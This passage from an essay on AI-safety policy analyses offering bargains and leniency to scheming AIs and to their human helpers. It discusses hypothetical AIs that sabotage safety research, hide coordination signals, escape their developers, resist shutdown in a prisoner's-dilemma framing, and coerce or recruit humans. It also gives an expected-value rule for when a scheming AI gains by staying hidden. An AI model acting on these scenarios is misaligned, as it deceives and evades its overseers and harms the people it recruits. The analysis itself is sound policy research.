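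False reports are a particular danger because an AI can fabricate evidence that could fool a helper. SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, and a leniency rule could use the same test. Helpers would lose immunity for lying or hiding evidence, but not for passing on a forgery that had deceived them.

### Offering the bargain to the AI

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It sabotages safety research when it can, but has at most a 1 percent chance of eventually gaining significant control over the future. A more capable model, possibly with different goals, will soon replace it. The developers offer to pay it for exposing its own misconduct, ending the sabotage, and revealing security flaws or secret signals between copies of itself.

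The AI can weigh the offer in the same terms as a human deciding whether to confess. Let t be its chance of achieving its goals by staying hidden, v the value of the offer as a share of what success would bring, and c the chance that the developers keep their promise. Accepting is better if cv > t. If t is 1 percent and v is 5 percent, the AI should accept if it thinks c is above 20 percent. If t is 10 percent and v is still 5 percent, it should refuse even if the developers are certain to keep their promise. Redwood therefore focuses on early models, whose evidence might help developers prevent a later one from seizing power.

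The main obstacle to a bargain with an AI is that the model may not trust the developer to keep its promise. Developers routinely deceive models in tests, and they control nearly everything a model sees. A model that confesses gives them valuable information at once. They could then retrain it without giving it what they promised, and it could not sue them.

Redwood suggests paying the money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds a way to identify genuine offers. A company would reserve certain tags for statements it guaranteed to be true, block outsiders from using them, and review every use each quarter. The company would also promise not to make false offers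 to versions of the model that had no information about the policy. This would make research harder, because researchers learn how models behave partly by deceiving them. A model could also still treat the policy itself as a possible test.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later essay, is more optimistic about credibility but raises other problems. A company cannot promise resources that belong to future generations. If AI improves very quickly, there may be little time between models too weak to need a deal and models too strong to accept one. The essay recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon, in which the AI provides evidence that humans can check immediately. But a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* notes that a misaligned AI may have no convincing proof of its misalignment, and suggests paying something for an admission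 and more for evidence.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the one small trial so far. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving its developers. In one version, an objection could also earn up to $4,000 for causes the model chose. Claude accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money changed its behavior no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish. The trial shows that a model may respond to being given a way to object. It is weaker evidence that payment would persuade a model that was hiding a plan.

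Paying for confessions could also encourage the misconduct. Transformer gives the example of paying $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which could give a model a reason to scheme and save the evidence. Similarly, a mafia boss or a cartel can profit from overly generous leniency.

The *Model Amnesty Project*, a proposal on an online forum, would offer a bargain to any AI that already runs independently of its developers. To qualify, the AI would need its own goals, possession of its code and a legal way to pay for its computing power. It would have to reveal itself, obey the law and accept limits on copying and improving itself. In return, humans would not shut it down or change its goals without its consent. They would shut down any such AI they found before it applied.

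The proposed amnesty for escaped AIs is closer to a leniency program, because humans would announce the offer in advance. The announcement is necessary to reach an AI nobody knows about, but it could also encourage escapes. A model still under its developer's control does not qualify, however well it behaves, so if it expects its developer to replace it, the offer gives it a reason to escape and then apply. Limiting the offer to AIs that escaped before a certain date would help, provided later models believed that nobody would extend the deadline.

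In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving legal rights to all AIs that match humans at most valuable work. They argue that under current law, humans and such AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. A company has reason to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has reason to resist, so each side does best by disabling the other first. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, since it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more powerful. This lack of credibility is also a serious objection to the *Model Amnesty Project*.

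Instead, they propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might supply a medical treatment in return for computing power, and either side would lose future deals by attacking the other. Cartels can last for the same reason, when their members value future profits. Suppose trade is worth 1 per year to each side, and each values a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain today. Continued trade is then worth 10, so a successful attack would be worthwhile if it gained the attacker 20 but not if it gained 8.

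The example also shows that the proposal may weaken as an AI becomes more powerful, because an attack may become easier and human labor less useful to it. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can continue even if AIs are better at everything, because an AI would gain by leaving less valuable work to humans and spending its own time on more valuable work. That explains why some trade would remain, but the AI might still gain more by taking what humans own.

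If AIs had property rights, an AI with a bank account could hire human accomplices more easily. But a court could also use the AI's money to compensate victims and reward informants.

### When the helper and the AI can both confess

If an AI could also gain by confessing, a helper would have one more partner to fear. Let q be the chance that the AI reports the crime with evidence good enough to convict him. With no other helpers, a 20 percent chance of independent discovery and a full penalty of 10, silence costs him 2 + 8q. Suppose he would also lose 3 from retaliation and lost income if he confessed. The effect then depends on whether he has to beat the AI to the police:

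| Rule | The helper confesses if q is above | His expected loss if the AI is certain to report |
|---|---|---|
| One race, both equally fast | 33% | 8 |
| One race, the AI always first | Never | 10 |
| His immunity does not depend on the AI | 12.5% | 3 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic form of a shared race. An AI can send a report within seconds, while a person may need days to find a lawyer. A helper who expects the AI to report first gains nothing by reporting. A shared first-in rule could therefore deter the people it was meant to persuade to report, although fear of the AI's report might stop some of them from taking the job.

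Separate offers make confession easier, but they deter less, because a lone helper can commit the crime and then report it, losing only 3. Where there are several helpers, the government could still give immunity only to the first helper to report, even if the AI reported earlier. A helper should still lose the chance of immunity once the police contact him, because otherwise he could safely wait to see whether the AI reported.

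An offer to the AI could also strengthen its hold over a helper. Its threat to report him becomes more believable if a deal protects it from the shutdown that might otherwise follow. It can then tell him to do another job or go to prison, much as a bribe-payer with immunity can force an official to do what he was paid to do. Giving the helper his own immunity weakens this threat, because he can go to the police himself.

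A reward for the AI would be riskier still if it covered evidence against humans. An AI could contact thousands of people, persuade a few to commit crimes and then report them for the reward. Developers could avoid this by rewarding only information about the AI itself, other AIs and security flaws, and never reports on people it had recruited. This would be a kind of ringleader exclusion, better justified than in cartels because an AI can recruit people so easily.

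With those limits, the two offers could support each other. A helper's messages and payment records could supply proof that a confessing AI may lack, and the AI's records could reveal helpers who didn't know about one another. Investigators should still check each account against independent evidence, since a helper may be repeating what the AI told him.
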